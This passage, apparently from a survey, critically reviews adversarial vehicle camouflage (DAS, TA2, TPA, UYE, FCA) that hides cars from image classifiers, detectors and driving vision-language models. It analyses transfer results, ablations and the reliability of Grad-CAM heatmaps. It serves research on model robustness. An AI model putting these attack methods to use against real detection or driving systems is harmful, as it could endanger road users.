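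Studies of vehicle camouflage have rarely used such tasks. Fang and colleagues asked people which method's camouflage best matched a reference area, and participants chose the new method 85.3 per cent of the time when it copied an element of the scene. This shows that the style matched well, but the participants already knew where the vehicle was. Xie and colleagues describe the time people take to find an object as a standard measure of camouflage, but they collected ratings instead.

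### What a natural look costs

Making UYE's pattern attract less attention also weakens the attack. In the last row, the predicted gaze is within 0.04 of the plain car's, but AP@0.5 on YOLOv8 rises to 0.439, compared with 0.556 for the plain car, so the attack has lost most of its strength. Ignoring appearance altogether gives the strongest attack, with an AP of 0.124 and almost the same predicted gaze as DAS. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation* (2026) also reports a trade-off between attack strength and visual stealth, which its method lets the user adjust.

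The trade-off is less regular in CNCA. The user describes the texture in words, such as "yellow black graffiti", and a diffusion model generates it. CNCA adds adjustable numbers to the encoded description and optimises them to fool YOLOv3. Each number must stay between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so a small $\tau$ keeps the texture close to the description.

| Limit $\tau$ | AP@0.5 on YOLOv3 | Naturalness score |
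|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.606 | 4.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 3.54 |
| 1 | 0.479 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.481 | 1.46 |
| None | 0.520 | 1.71 |

Lyu and colleagues call the trade-off between attack strength and naturalness inevitable. Raising the limit from 0.1 to 0.5 does strengthen the attack and make the patterns less natural, but above 0.5 the patterns become both weaker and less natural. The optimiser may work poorly once the values leave the range that the diffusion model can handle, so limiting them can help both the attack and the appearance.

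Li and colleagues improved DAS too. They trained a network to predict their participants' naturalness ratings and added its score to the DAS objective. Eleven new participants rated the resulting pattern 18.93 per cent more natural than the original, and its attack was 2.70 per cent stronger, so the original's loss of naturalness was evidently partly avoidable. Even so, no version they tested scored above about 2.6 out of 5 for naturalness.

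An optimiser will also exploit whatever an appearance loss fails to measure. Fang and colleagues first trained their image editor to copy the style of the surroundings, then added a term to fool a detector. The editor then shifted the vehicle's colours in ways that helped the attack but hardly changed the style loss, so the team had to add another loss to preserve the colours. DAS's edge term and UYE's naturalness score have the same weakness, since each controls only the part of a pattern's appearance that it measures.

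## Whether models share attention and whether moving it causes the errors

The case for attacking attention assumes that different models have similar heatmaps for the same object and that disturbing those heatmaps makes the models fail. Models could have similar heatmaps even if the heatmaps play no part in the failures. Suppose every detector relies on a car's wheels and windows, and a pattern disrupts those features. The detectors would then miss the car and their heatmaps would show low values over it, but neither effect would have caused the other.

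### The panda

In the DAS paper, Wang and colleagues computed heatmaps for one photograph of a panda on four classifiers. They calculated the structural similarity (SSIM) of each pair of maps and called the results "comparatively high". For TA2, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on six convolutional networks, again using a photograph of a panda, and also showed maps from several layers.

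One photograph can show that heatmaps sometimes agree, but not how often they do or whether they agree on cars. We should expect some agreement when a picture has one obvious subject, because every classifier that labels it correctly probably relies on that subject.

SSIM also needs a baseline here, because it compares two pictures window by window and equals 1 wherever both are blank. Two heatmaps that are blank over the same 70 per cent of the picture would still score 0.70 overall, even if they had nothing in common over the panda and SSIM averaged 0 there.

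Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) in effect ran the missing control in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception-V3 with random numbers, block by block from the output down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. Measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps stayed among the most similar to their originals, alongside those of Guided Backprop, which hardly change when the weights are scrambled. A high SSIM between heatmaps from two trained networks is therefore weak evidence that the networks have learned to use the same features.

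### Larger comparisons

*Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) provides a much better test. Using 19 networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, it checked whether one network's heatmap was useful to another, rather than whether the heatmaps looked alike.

1. Network A produces a heatmap of a photograph. The method, iGOS++, searches for small regions that are enough to keep A confident.
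2. The software blurs the photograph, then restores the pixels in order of heat, hottest first.
3. Network B processes each partly restored picture, and the software records its confidence in the right label.
4. The score is B's average confidence over the whole process, rescaled so that 0 is its usual confidence on blurred pictures and 1 its usual confidence on complete ones.

The table lists five of the networks. VGG-19 and ResNet-50 are older convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-T is a newer one that borrows design ideas from transformers, and Swin-T and DeiT-S are transformers.

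| Heatmap from | Tested on VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Swin-T | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| DeiT-S | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 1.01 |

The overlap is large but not symmetrical. Regions that matter to ResNet-50 are nearly as useful to the transformers as to VGG-19, while regions that matter to ConvNeXt-T are much less useful to VGG-19. Jiang and colleagues suggest that older networks use fewer features, most of which newer networks also use. If so, ResNet-50 was a fortunate choice of source model for DAS and TA2.

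These scores measure whether a region is *sufficient* for another network, but an attacker needs it to be *necessary*. Jiang and colleagues also did the reverse, blanking out the hottest pixels first, so a lower average means a more damaging map. ResNet-50's map gave 0.10 on ResNet-50 itself, 0.11 on VGG-19, 0.20 on ConvNeXt-T, 0.23 on Swin-T and 0.22 on DeiT-S. On the last three, the networks' own maps gave between 0.14 and 0.16. A map from another network therefore does less damage than the network's own, but still a lot. This is the best support in this literature for the claim that models share attention, though it concerns blanked-out pixels in ordinary photographs rather than painted cars.

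The same experiments also suggest why damaging one hot region may not be enough. Jiang and colleagues divided each picture into 49 patches and searched for the smallest sets of patches that kept at least 90 per cent of a network's confidence. ResNet-50 had about 7 such sets per picture. Versions of it with more modern training had 10 or 11, so they could use other parts of the object if one was damaged. Swin-T had about 9, and it also tolerated the loss of patches within each set. On average, the search found 7,268 reduced sets per picture that kept half of Swin-T's confidence, compared with 297 for ResNet-50. Most of this difference came from how the networks normalise their features, not from the choice between convolution and self-attention.

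When Jiang and colleagues plotted the networks by similarity, older convolutional networks, newer ones, ConvNeXt and the transformers formed separate groups. Transformers trained partly to imitate a convolutional network lay closer to the convolutional networks. This fits the explanation that shared training produces shared attention. Jiang and colleagues also point out that all the networks use similar features on many individual pictures, and that the differences emerge only over a large set. The panda picture could easily be one on which the networks use similar features.

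Work from 2026 suggests the same but is harder to interpret. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compares three vision transformers and finds that they highlight similar object regions but weight the parts and the surroundings differently. It gives examples rather than a score. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, report that convolutional networks have diffuse heatmaps, while transformers' heatmaps highlight small distinctive details. But they used a different heatmap method for each type of network, which may explain some of the difference. For Mamba, another type of network, they found that the heatmaps covered almost the same area as human gaze but had almost no correlation with it in strength. Whether two maps count as similar can therefore depend entirely on the measure.

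Using Grad-CAM for every network wouldn't solve the problem, because it assumes a roughly linear relationship between the feature maps and the class score, which doesn't hold in transformers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 heatmap methods on eight networks and found that rankings of the methods on convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers. If a transformer's Grad-CAM map differs from ResNet-50's, the transformer may use different evidence, or the map may be wrong.

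### Why lowering the heat also lowers the score

The claim that moving attention *causes* the errors is harder to test, because Grad-CAM computes its heatmap from the class score. ResNet-50 shows the connection most clearly. Its last step averages each feature map $A^k$ over the $Z$ squares of the grid, multiplies each average by a learned weight $w_k$, and adds a constant $b$:

$$y = b + \sum_k w_k \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k .$$

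The gradient of $y$ is $w_k/Z$ at every square of channel $k$, so Grad-CAM's channel weight $\alpha_k$ is also $w_k/Z$. Adding up the weighted maps over the whole grid, before setting negative totals to zero, gives

$$\sum_{i,j} \sum_k \alpha_k A_{ij}^k = y - b .$$

The total heat therefore equals the class score minus a constant $b$. Setting negative totals to zero can only increase the heat, so if $H$ is the heat that remains, the score can't exceed $b + H$. A texture that drives the whole map towards zero also forces down the score for "car".

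Suppose the heatmap has 8 units of heat on the car, 2 on the road and no negative totals. If new paint reduces the car's heat to 2, the "car" score drops by 6. If it also raises the road's heat to 8, the score doesn't change. In such a network, moving attention off the car doesn't lower the score unless the total attention falls. DAS uses a variant of the heatmap formula with different weights, so the relationship is only approximate, but the same doubt applies to its description of the attack as distraction.

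Moving attention can matter more for a detector, because a candidate box depends mostly on features near it. But TPA's heatmap is also computed from the detector's confidence. It multiplies each feature by its gradient, which estimates how much the confidence would fall if that feature disappeared. A loss that lowers the heatmap's values on the car therefore acts on the same evidence as FCA's loss, which lowers the confidence directly.

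Still, the heat in an attention map doesn't always track the model's prediction. Detectors commonly convert a raw score into a confidence $p$ between 0 and 1 with a curve whose slope is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.25 at a confidence of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at both 0.01 and 0.99. A map built from the gradient of that confidence can therefore fade either because the confidence that a car is present has dropped close to 0 or because it has risen close to 1.

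A prediction can also change while the heatmap stays the same. Suppose a classifier scores "car" at 10 and "waffle" at 9, and new paint adds a feature that raises "waffle" to 11 but has no weight for "car". The prediction changes to "waffle", but the heatmap for "car" stays the same.

### What the ablations show

Wang and colleagues optimised three versions of TA2 with the appearance terms unchanged and tested each on the six classifiers. Average accuracy fell by 22.7 points with the distraction loss alone, 25.7 with the wrong-class attention loss alone and 27.2 with both. The plain smiling-face texture lowered average accuracy by less than 2 points, so the attack terms clearly caused most of the drop.

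Surprisingly, the distraction loss did less than the wrong-class loss, although it attacks the heatmap that models are supposed to share. Adding it to the wrong-class loss gained only 1.4 points on average, and no more than 2.8 on any classifier. Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that attention plays a critical role in models' decisions. But both losses act on heatmaps, and no version only lowered the "car" score, so the ablation can't show that attention matters more than the score.

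Zhang and colleagues ran a similar ablation for TPA, computing patterns on YOLOv3. The table gives attack success rates, counted as in FCA, out of the cars that the detector found before the attack.

| Test detector | Suppress heat on the car | Raise heat on the background | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 76.2% | 24.2% | 83.3% |
| Mask R-CNN | 61.7% | 22.8% | 68.3% |
| RetinaNet | 66.8% | 20.0% | 72.2% |
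| YOLOv5 | 29.0% | 26.7% | 31.0% |
| SSD | 78.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
| Deformable DETR | 64.8% | 71.2% | 68.5% |

On the first three detectors, suppression accounts for most of the attack's success, and the background term adds 5 to 7 points. On SSD and Deformable DETR, the background term works better alone than with suppression. The detectors differed even more on a version that ignored average heat and only evened out the car's heat while concentrating the background's. With one setting, it succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time against SSD, but only 20.0 per cent against Faster R-CNN and 15.0 per cent against RetinaNet. If all these camouflage patterns worked by disrupting the same attention in every detector, the ranking of the losses should be more consistent across detectors.

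Zhang and colleagues also ran a comparison close to the control that TA2 lacks. They re-created FCA's output loss and DAS's heatmap loss with the same pattern size and smoothing. The success rates for each loss, averaged over the six test detectors, are below.

| Source model | FCA's output loss | DAS's heatmap loss | TPA's heatmap loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 45.6% | 43.5% | 67.3% |
| YOLOv5 | 66.4% | 61.5% | 75.1% |
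| Faster R-CNN | 62.9% | 59.0% | 66.2% |
| RetinaNet | 63.4% | 60.6% | 65.2% |

DAS's loss did slightly worse than FCA's output loss with every source model, which is evidence against the idea that attacking the heatmap makes a pattern transfer. TPA's loss did better than both, beating FCA's by 22 points with YOLOv3 but by only 2 to 9 points with the others. However, Zhang and colleagues were promoting TPA, and they chose its settings by comparing results on the test detectors. They also report that TPA's averaging over altered copies of each picture raised success rates by about 20 per cent, and they don't list this averaging among the conditions they held equal. Most of TPA's lead could come from the averaging, which might help an output loss too.

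### How far to trust the heatmaps

The attention view also assumes that the heatmap shows what the model relies on. Adebayo and colleagues proposed that, at minimum, a heatmap should change when the network's weights are randomized and when the network is trained on randomly shuffled labels. Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backprop failed. Grad-CAM's maps also became more disconnected after training on shuffled labels. DAS's loss aims to produce disconnected maps like these, which in this test came from a network that had learned nothing useful about the objects.

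Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the network. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2024) describes a network built so that it can't use part of the image, and Grad-CAM highlighted that part anyway. An attack optimised against such a map may therefore reduce the highlighting of a region that has no influence on the network's output.

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a related test on a network trained on pictures containing a planted marker. Grad-CAM's hottest point fell on the marker in every marked picture. In clean pictures, it still fell on the marker's usual position 92 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a simpler gradient map. The textbook treats this as a strength of Grad-CAM because it exposes the network's hidden reliance on that position. For camouflage studies, it is a warning that a spot can be hot even when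 nothing there supports the label.

According to *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), two groups showed in 2019 that tiny changes to a picture can be designed to alter its heatmap while leaving the network's output almost the same. This is the most relevant result for camouflage, which also changes the picture and not the model. It means that a scattered heatmap doesn't guarantee an error.

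Altering the network itself gives even more control over the map. Viering, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How to Manipulate CNNs to Make Them Lie*, altered a network so that Grad-CAM produced any map they wanted, with accuracy essentially unchanged. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, trained networks to give misleading maps without affecting their decisions, and proposed a map based on the contrast between labels as a remedy. Both studies show that the map need not follow the decision, but because these networks were deliberately altered, the results don't show that Grad-CAM misleads on ordinary ones.

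### A useful loss with the wrong explanation

Attention attacks can be useful even if models don't share attention or moving it doesn't cause the errors. Chen and colleagues' best heatmap loss raised errors on unseen networks by 13 points over a standard attack, whatever the reason. A heatmap loss might help simply because it spreads the attack over many features, or because it stops the optimiser from concentrating on the one that lowers the score fastest.

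The explanation matters for predicting where a pattern will fail. If shared attention causes transfer, transfer should be weak wherever heatmaps differ, which Wang and colleagues suggest is why TA2 does worse on transformers. If the heatmap loss is just a good way to weaken class evidence, the similarity of two models' heatmaps may predict transfer poorly, and a better-designed output loss could replace the heatmap loss.

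An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing two unusual patterns, optimised with the same renderer, coverage, source model and number of steps.

| Pattern | Source model's heatmap | Source model's scores | Result if moving attention causes errors | Result if losing class evidence does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat only | moves off the car | stay the same for all labels | fools unseen models | has little effect |
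| Score only | stays the same | falls for "car" | has little effect | fools unseen models |

In principle, heat can move from the car to the road on a network like ResNet-50 without changing the score, as the example above showed. The score can also fall without changing the heatmap if the paint adds evidence against "car" in squares that are already cold, because Grad-CAM discards negative totals. The researchers would need several source models and many random starting textures, since two single patterns could differ by chance. They should also check the unseen models' heatmaps with a method not used in the optimisation, such as the one Jiang and colleagues used, to see whether attention moved in the photographs where those models failed.

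A simpler version would optimize one pattern with an ordinary output loss and another with a heatmap loss, stopping each when the source model's average confidence in "car" had dropped to the same level, say 0.2. If the heatmap pattern still fooled more of the unseen models, attacking the heatmap would be helping the pattern transfer in some way beyond lowering the source model's confidence.

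## How well the patterns transfer in their designers' digital tests

The DAS, TA2 and TPA papers do not include that experiment, but they report how much each pattern reduced the performance of models that were not used to compute it. In rendered images, all three patterns transferred between convolutional networks. The evidence for transformers and vision-language models is much weaker.

### DAS on four classifiers and four detectors

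Wang and colleagues tested their two DAS patterns, one from ResNet-50 and one from YOLOv4, on the 3,000 CARLA pictures they had set aside. The camera looked down at the car at angles from 22.5 degrees to directly overhead, so there were no street-level views. The table gives accuracy for the classifiers and P@0.5 for the detectors, both in per cent.

| Target model | Plain car | MeshAdv | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
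| Inception-V3 | 74.4 | 42.3 | 39.9 |
| VGG-19 | 40.6 | 32.4 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 73.5 | 35.3 | 32.5 |
| DenseNet | 71.9 | 58.0 | 55.4 |
| **Mean of classifiers** | 65.1 | 42.0 | 39.5 |
| YOLOv5 | 92.1 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| SSD | 81.5 | 66.4 | 65.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 86.0 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| Mask R-CNN | 89.2 | 80.8 | 70.2 |
| **Mean of detectors** | 87.2 | 72.9 | 67.7 |

A pattern computed on ResNet-50 transfers to four other classifiers, cutting their average accuracy by more than 25 points. The detectors lose less, about 20 points on average.

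The evidence for attacking the heatmap is weaker. MeshAdv is the most informative rival because Wang and colleagues computed it on the same two source models, but it attacks the model's output instead of its heatmap. DAS beat it by only 2.5 points on the classifiers and 5 on the detectors, and MeshAdv was very slightly ahead on YOLOv5. Each figure comes from a single pattern, so a second run with a different random start might change the smaller gaps. The other two rivals did worse on average. CAMOU scored 46.4 on the classifiers and 73.5 on the detectors, and UPC scored 48.6 and 79.0.

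The largest drop was on ResNet-152, a deeper version of the source network. The control in the TA2 paper suggests a cause other than the similarity between the two networks.

### TA2 and the smiling face without an attack

For TA2, Wang and colleagues reused the same pictures, kept ResNet-50 as the source model and added two target classifiers, ResNeXt-101 and GoogLeNet. They counted six labels as correct: taxi, jeep, sports car, racing car, convertible and limousine. They counted other ImageNet labels, such as "minivan" and "beach wagon", as errors, so some successful attacks may only have changed the label from one kind of car to another.

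They also tested two textures that nobody had optimised to fool a model: the smiling face from which DAS and TA2 start, and an ordinary camouflage print. The table compares them with TA2. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of pictures that the network labelled correctly with the plain car and incorrectly with the painted one.

| Network | Accuracy, plain car | Accuracy, smiling face | Accuracy, TA2 | ASR, smiling face | ASR, ordinary camouflage | ASR, TA2 |
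|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 40.6 | 58.0 | 28.9 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 40.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 73.5 | 55.0 | 28.6 | 33.5 | 34.9 | 64.3 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 60.2 | 51.0 | 30.4 | 36.5 | 20.5 | 61.7 |
| DenseNet | 71.9 | 75.4 | 46.7 | 13.7 | 16.6 | 40.8 |
| Inception-V3 | 74.4 | 62.2 | 32.6 | 24.4 | 27.4 | 54.0 |
| GoogLeNet | 64.8 | 72.8 | 55.3 | 8.4 | 25.2 | 25.0 |
| **Mean** | 64.2 | 62.4 | 37.1 | 20.5 | 24.6 | 47.6 |

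The averages confirm that repainting the car doesn't explain TA2's effect. The smiling face has only a small effect on average, but it lowers ResNet-152's score by more than 18 points and raises VGG-19's by more than 17.

The choice of baseline changes how evenly TA2 appears to transfer. Compared with the plain car, its effect looks very uneven, with drops ranging from 9 points on GoogLeNet to 45 on ResNet-152. Compared with the smiling face, the drops range only from 17 points on GoogLeNet to 30 on Inception-V3, with 26 on ResNet-152. Much of the apparent similarity between ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 therefore comes from the face's own effect on ResNet-152. The effect added by the optimisation transfers more evenly, as the designers hoped.

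The smiling face, the control, has an ASR of 20.5 per cent although it barely changes average accuracy, because this ASR doesn't count the pictures that a network gets wrong without the pattern but right with it. Any new paint would therefore produce an ASR of roughly 20 to 25 per cent on these networks. On GoogLeNet, TA2's ASR is no higher than the ordinary camouflage's.

TA2's lead over its rivals also depends on the measure. It lowered average accuracy by 27.2 points, compared with 22.7 for DAS, 18.6 for MeshAdv and 16.8 for TPA. Its ASR was 47.6 per cent, only slightly higher than DAS (46.1) and TPA (45.9). TPA made VGG-19 mislabel 45 per cent of the pictures it had labelled correctly, compared with 40 per cent for TA2. But TPA's paint also helped VGG-19 recognise the car where it had previously failed, in about 15 per cent of all the pictures, compared with under 5 per cent for TA2.

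The comparison put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues restricted every pattern to the parts of the car that TA2 paints, although FCA is designed to cover the whole body. They also adapted some attacks, including FCA and TPA, from detection to classification. FCA lowered average accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 6 for the ordinary camouflage. The results are therefore stronger evidence that TA2 transfers between models than that it does so better than other methods.

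### Making a model give one chosen label

When Wang and colleagues added a term that pushed for one chosen wrong label, other networks seldom gave it, but the rates varied widely.

| Network | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 15.07% |
| ResNet-152 | 14.22% |
| VGG-19 | 3.42% |
| GoogLeNet | 2.04% |
| DenseNet | 1.51% |
| Inception-V3 | 0.09% |

ResNeXt-101 and ResNet-152 are closely related in design to the source model, and their rates are at least four times those of the other networks. The rate for Inception-V3 is about what random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would give. The false evidence that TA2 adds therefore seems to depend heavily on the source model's design. For comparison, Wang and colleagues cite targeted rates of about 2 to 8 per cent for AdvCam in similar settings.

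### Transformers and vision-language models

Wang and colleagues also tried TA2 on six vision transformers and five vision-language models, which accept a picture and answer in text.

| Type of model | Models tested | Average ASR | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 6 | 47.6% | 25.0% (GoogLeNet) | 64.3% (ResNet-152) |
| Vision transformers | 6 | 29.5% | 24.2% (DeiT-T) | 36.6% (ViT-T) |
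| Vision-language models | 5 | 17.1% | 0.2% (BLIP-2, 6.7b) | 36.5% (Otter) |

They conclude that TA2 remains partly effective across model designs. But they don't report results for the smiling face or the ordinary camouflage on the last two groups. If new paint alone affected transformers as much as convolutional networks, it would account for 20 to 25 of the 29.5 points, and the optimisation would have added only 5 to 9. For the three DeiT models, at 24 to 26 per cent, the optimisation would have added almost nothing. Transformers may be less sensitive to ordinary paint, in which case the optimisation would account for more of the effect. Testing the two control textures on the same models would settle this.

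The average for the vision-language models is not very informative because the individual results differ so much. Otter was about as vulnerable as the most vulnerable transformer, while the larger BLIP-2 model was almost unaffected. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the attack better. Their best evidence is that the attack's success rate was 11.6 per cent on the smaller BLIP-2 model and 0.2 per cent on the larger one. But the rate was 7.5 per cent on PandaGPT-13b, which is larger than either. One pair of related models is not enough to separate the effect of size from the effects of design and training.

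### TPA on six detectors

Zhang and colleagues tested TPA on a smaller set of 600 pictures, but computed it separately on each of four source detectors. The rows of success rates show how much the result depends on the source. Figures in brackets are for a source and target of the same design.

| Measure and source model | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | YOLOv5 | SSD | RetinaNet | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
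| AP, plain car | 89.1 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 84.3 | 90.1 | 90.3 |
| AP, pattern from YOLOv3 | 20.6 | 33.8 | 70.7 | 28.2 | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| ASR, pattern from YOLOv3 | 83.3% | 68.3% | 31.0% | 80.5% | 72.2% | 68.5% |
| ASR, pattern from YOLOv5 | 77.3% | 72.0% | (78.2%) | 86.4% | 53.3% | 83.3% |
| ASR, pattern from Faster R-CNN | (92.7%) | 77.0% | 12.3% | 81.9% | 77.0% | 56.2% |
| ASR, pattern from RetinaNet | 89.8% | 75.2% | 15.3% | 72.7% | (85.8%) | 52.2% |

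Zhang and colleagues call all six targets black-box models, but the YOLOv5 target is the same model as the YOLOv5 source, so its 78.2 per cent figure does not measure transfer between models. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet also serve as both sources and targets, though in different software versions.

The patterns transferred well in most of the other tests. The pattern from YOLOv3 hid the car from Faster R-CNN in 83.3 per cent of the pictures where that model had found the plain car. YOLOv5 was the clear exception. The YOLOv3 pattern hid the car from it in 31.0 per cent of such pictures, and the patterns from Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet did so in 12 to 15 per cent. Zhang and colleagues leave its resistance to future work.

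The transfer is also lopsided. The pattern from YOLOv5 succeeded 77.3 per cent of the time against Faster R-CNN, while the pattern from Faster R-CNN succeeded 12.3 per cent of the time against YOLOv5. A symmetrical measure of heatmap similarity, such as SSIM, couldn't predict both figures. The difference might come from a one-sided overlap like the one Jiang and colleagues found between classifiers, with YOLOv5 relying on the same features as Faster R-CNN plus several more. YOLOv5 could also simply be harder to fool.

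The pattern from YOLOv3 has nearly the same attack success rate (ASR) on Deformable DETR as on RetinaNet, but leaves a much higher AP, 68.0 compared with 44.9. The ASR is calculated at a single confidence threshold, while AP is calculated over many. Suppose a detector draws a correct box around every painted car with a confidence of 0.2, and draws no false boxes. At a threshold of 0.5 it misses every car, so the ASR is 100 per cent, but its AP is still perfect because every box is correct. On Deformable DETR, the pattern probably lowered the confidence of many correct boxes without removing them, and a lower threshold would recover some of the cars.

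TPA's tests include no unoptimised texture, but one of the unsuccessful attacks used for comparison can serve as a rough substitute. Zhang and colleagues adapted the attention-guided attack of Wu and colleagues to a pattern the same size as TPA's. The version they computed on YOLOv5 had a success rate of 40.0 per cent on SSD but only 0.8 to 12.2 per cent on the other five detectors. Painting that much of the car therefore has little effect on most of these detectors, so TPA's high success rates on them must come mainly from the optimisation. TPA's 80.5 per cent on SSD is less impressive because SSD is so easily disturbed.

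SSD was weak here, but when Wang and colleagues tested DAS, SSD lost the least precision of the four detectors, and they called it evidently more robust. A detector's vulnerability seems to depend on its training and the test pictures as well as its design.

The main reason for caution about TPA's results is how the detectors were trained. Every detector, both source and target, was trained first on VisDrone2019, a collection of drone pictures, and then on Zhang and colleagues' own CARLA pictures, which show the vehicle from steep angles between 50 and 90 degrees. All the detectors therefore specialised in finding the same simulated car from above. They could easily have learned the same shortcuts, and a pattern that breaks a shared shortcut would transfer well between them but not to a detector trained differently.

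The failed pattern also changed the car's colour, yet most of the detectors still found the car, which suggests they weren't relying on the simplest shortcut, its original colour. They could still have relied on less obvious ones, such as the shape of this particular car's roof or the contrast at the edge of its windscreen. A better test would use detectors that were not trained on these pictures.

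### Newer detectors

The target models in these tests are now old. The convolutional classifiers date from 2014 to 2017, and the detectors from 2015 to 2020. The vision-language models date from 2022 and 2023 and are several generations behind those of late 2026.

UYE's tests use detectors closer to current ones and avoid the problem of shared CARLA training. Xie and colleagues computed the pattern on DINOv2 and tested it on detectors trained on ordinary COCO photographs. Two of them, Co-DETR and GroundingDINO, are from 2023, and GroundingDINO looks for objects that the user names in text. The table shows AP@0.5 results, including those for UYE's base pattern, which involves no attack on a model.

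| Surface | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | GroundingDINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain car | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.606 |
| Base pattern, no attack | 0.247 | 0.452 | 0.540 | 0.341 |
| TPA | 0.182 | 0.291 | 0.478 | 0.232 |
| DAS | 0.120 | 0.325 | 0.310 | 0.146 |
| FCA | 0.151 | 0.212 | 0.278 | 0.202 |
| UYE | 0.137 | 0.218 | 0.277 | 0.120 |

UYE roughly halves Co-DETR's score and cuts GroundingDINO's by four fifths, so attention-based patterns can transfer to detectors of this generation. The base pattern alone, without the attack on attention, produces about two thirds of UYE's effect on Faster R-CNN and more than half on GroundingDINO, but less than a fifth on Co-DETR. The Co-DETR result is therefore the best evidence here that attacking attention has an effect beyond that of blending into the background.

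On this detector, FCA, which has no attention term, does as well as UYE, and TPA barely improves on the base pattern. Attacking a heatmap is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer to a newer detector. Liu and colleagues tested DAS on a wider range of detectors and likewise found that it kept some effect on its source model, YOLOv3, and on related networks but lost much of it on dissimilar ones.

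### Newer multimodal models

Kong, Yu and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct recent test of DAS on a multimodal model in *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*. They rendered a painted car in CARLA and gave the images to Dolphins, a vision-language model that describes traffic scenes and suggests what the driver should do. DAS succeeded in 36 per cent of the planning cases, 16 per cent of the prediction cases and 5 per cent of the perception cases, while a random texture succeeded in none. The three DAS results average 19 per cent, although the paper gives the average as 22.

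DAS has a modest effect by that measure, but almost none by a second measure in the same paper. Kong and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4 to score Dolphins' answers out of 10, with its answers about the plain car set at 10. The answers averaged 8.2 with the random texture and 7.9 with DAS. It is also odd that a pattern meant to hide a car affects planning so much more than perception.

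Their own pattern, UCA, succeeded in 54 per cent of cases and brought the score down to 4.3. It uses no heatmap, and instead pushes the model's internal image features away from their normal values. But they computed UCA on the model they were attacking, while DAS was designed for ordinary vision models. They say UCA still works mainly in this white-box setting, so the gap between 54 and 19 per cent reflects access to the target as well as the quality of the method.

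Digital attacks on vision-language models also have difficulty transferring between models. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) describes an attack that targets such a model's self-attention rather than a heatmap. The altered images still worked when the user's question changed, but they transferred poorly to other models, as did those from the three other attacks tested. *Attention Hijacking* suggests that vision-language models differ in too many parts, including the image encoder, the language model and the layers that connect them, for one model's attention pattern to carry over to another.

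However, camouflage developed against other models can also affect multimodal models. Fang and colleagues trained their image editor against one detector, without an attention term, and also tested the edited pictures on other models. The table shows how often multimodal language models could still tell that a vehicle was present.

| Pictures | Unedited | Edited to fool Faster R-CNN | Edited to fool ViTDet |
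|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial photographs (LINZ) | 96.3% | 10.7% | 11.3% |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 87.5% | 31.8% | 33.0% |

These drops are far larger than those TA2 or DAS achieved on a vision-language model. But the editor has a big advantage because it repaints each vehicle for a single picture. Its edits also blend the vehicle into the scene, so if a model misses a car that is only a small patch of colour in an aerial photograph, a person may have trouble seeing it too.

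## Why retests rank the same methods differently

DAS came first on average when its designers tested it. Two years later, it did worse than a random pattern in a retest by Suryanto and colleagues, who designed ACTIVE. In 2026, Xie and colleagues tested it against their own method, UYE, and seven others, and on Faster R-CNN it beat them all. The teams used different renderers, painted different amounts of the car and viewed it from different angles, and each of these choices can change the ranking.

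### Reflections on the paint

Suryanto and colleagues tested four patterns on YOLOv3 twice, first in the renderer each pattern was designed for and then in Unreal Engine, the game engine CARLA runs on. The plain car scored 99.57 in Unreal Engine. The last column compares each pattern's effect in the two renderers. It uses 99.57 as the baseline for both because the team gives no score for a plain car in the original renderers.

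| Pattern | AP@0.5, original renderer | AP@0.5, Unreal Engine | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88.55 | 96.09 | 68% |
| FCA | 52.05 | 92.28 | 85% |
| DTA | 16.91 | 41.95 | 30% |
| ACTIVE | 1.28 | 7.29 | 6% |

DAS and FCA rely on a renderer that leaves out reflections. In Unreal Engine, the car has a metallic finish, and the team found that glare hid most of both textures. DTA and ACTIVE learned from pictures that contained reflections, so glare hid much less of their textures.

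However, the four patterns rank in the same order in both columns. The change of renderer made FCA almost useless, but DAS was already last in its original renderer, where it lowered the score by only 11 points. Suryanto and colleagues attribute that weak result to DAS covering only part of the car.

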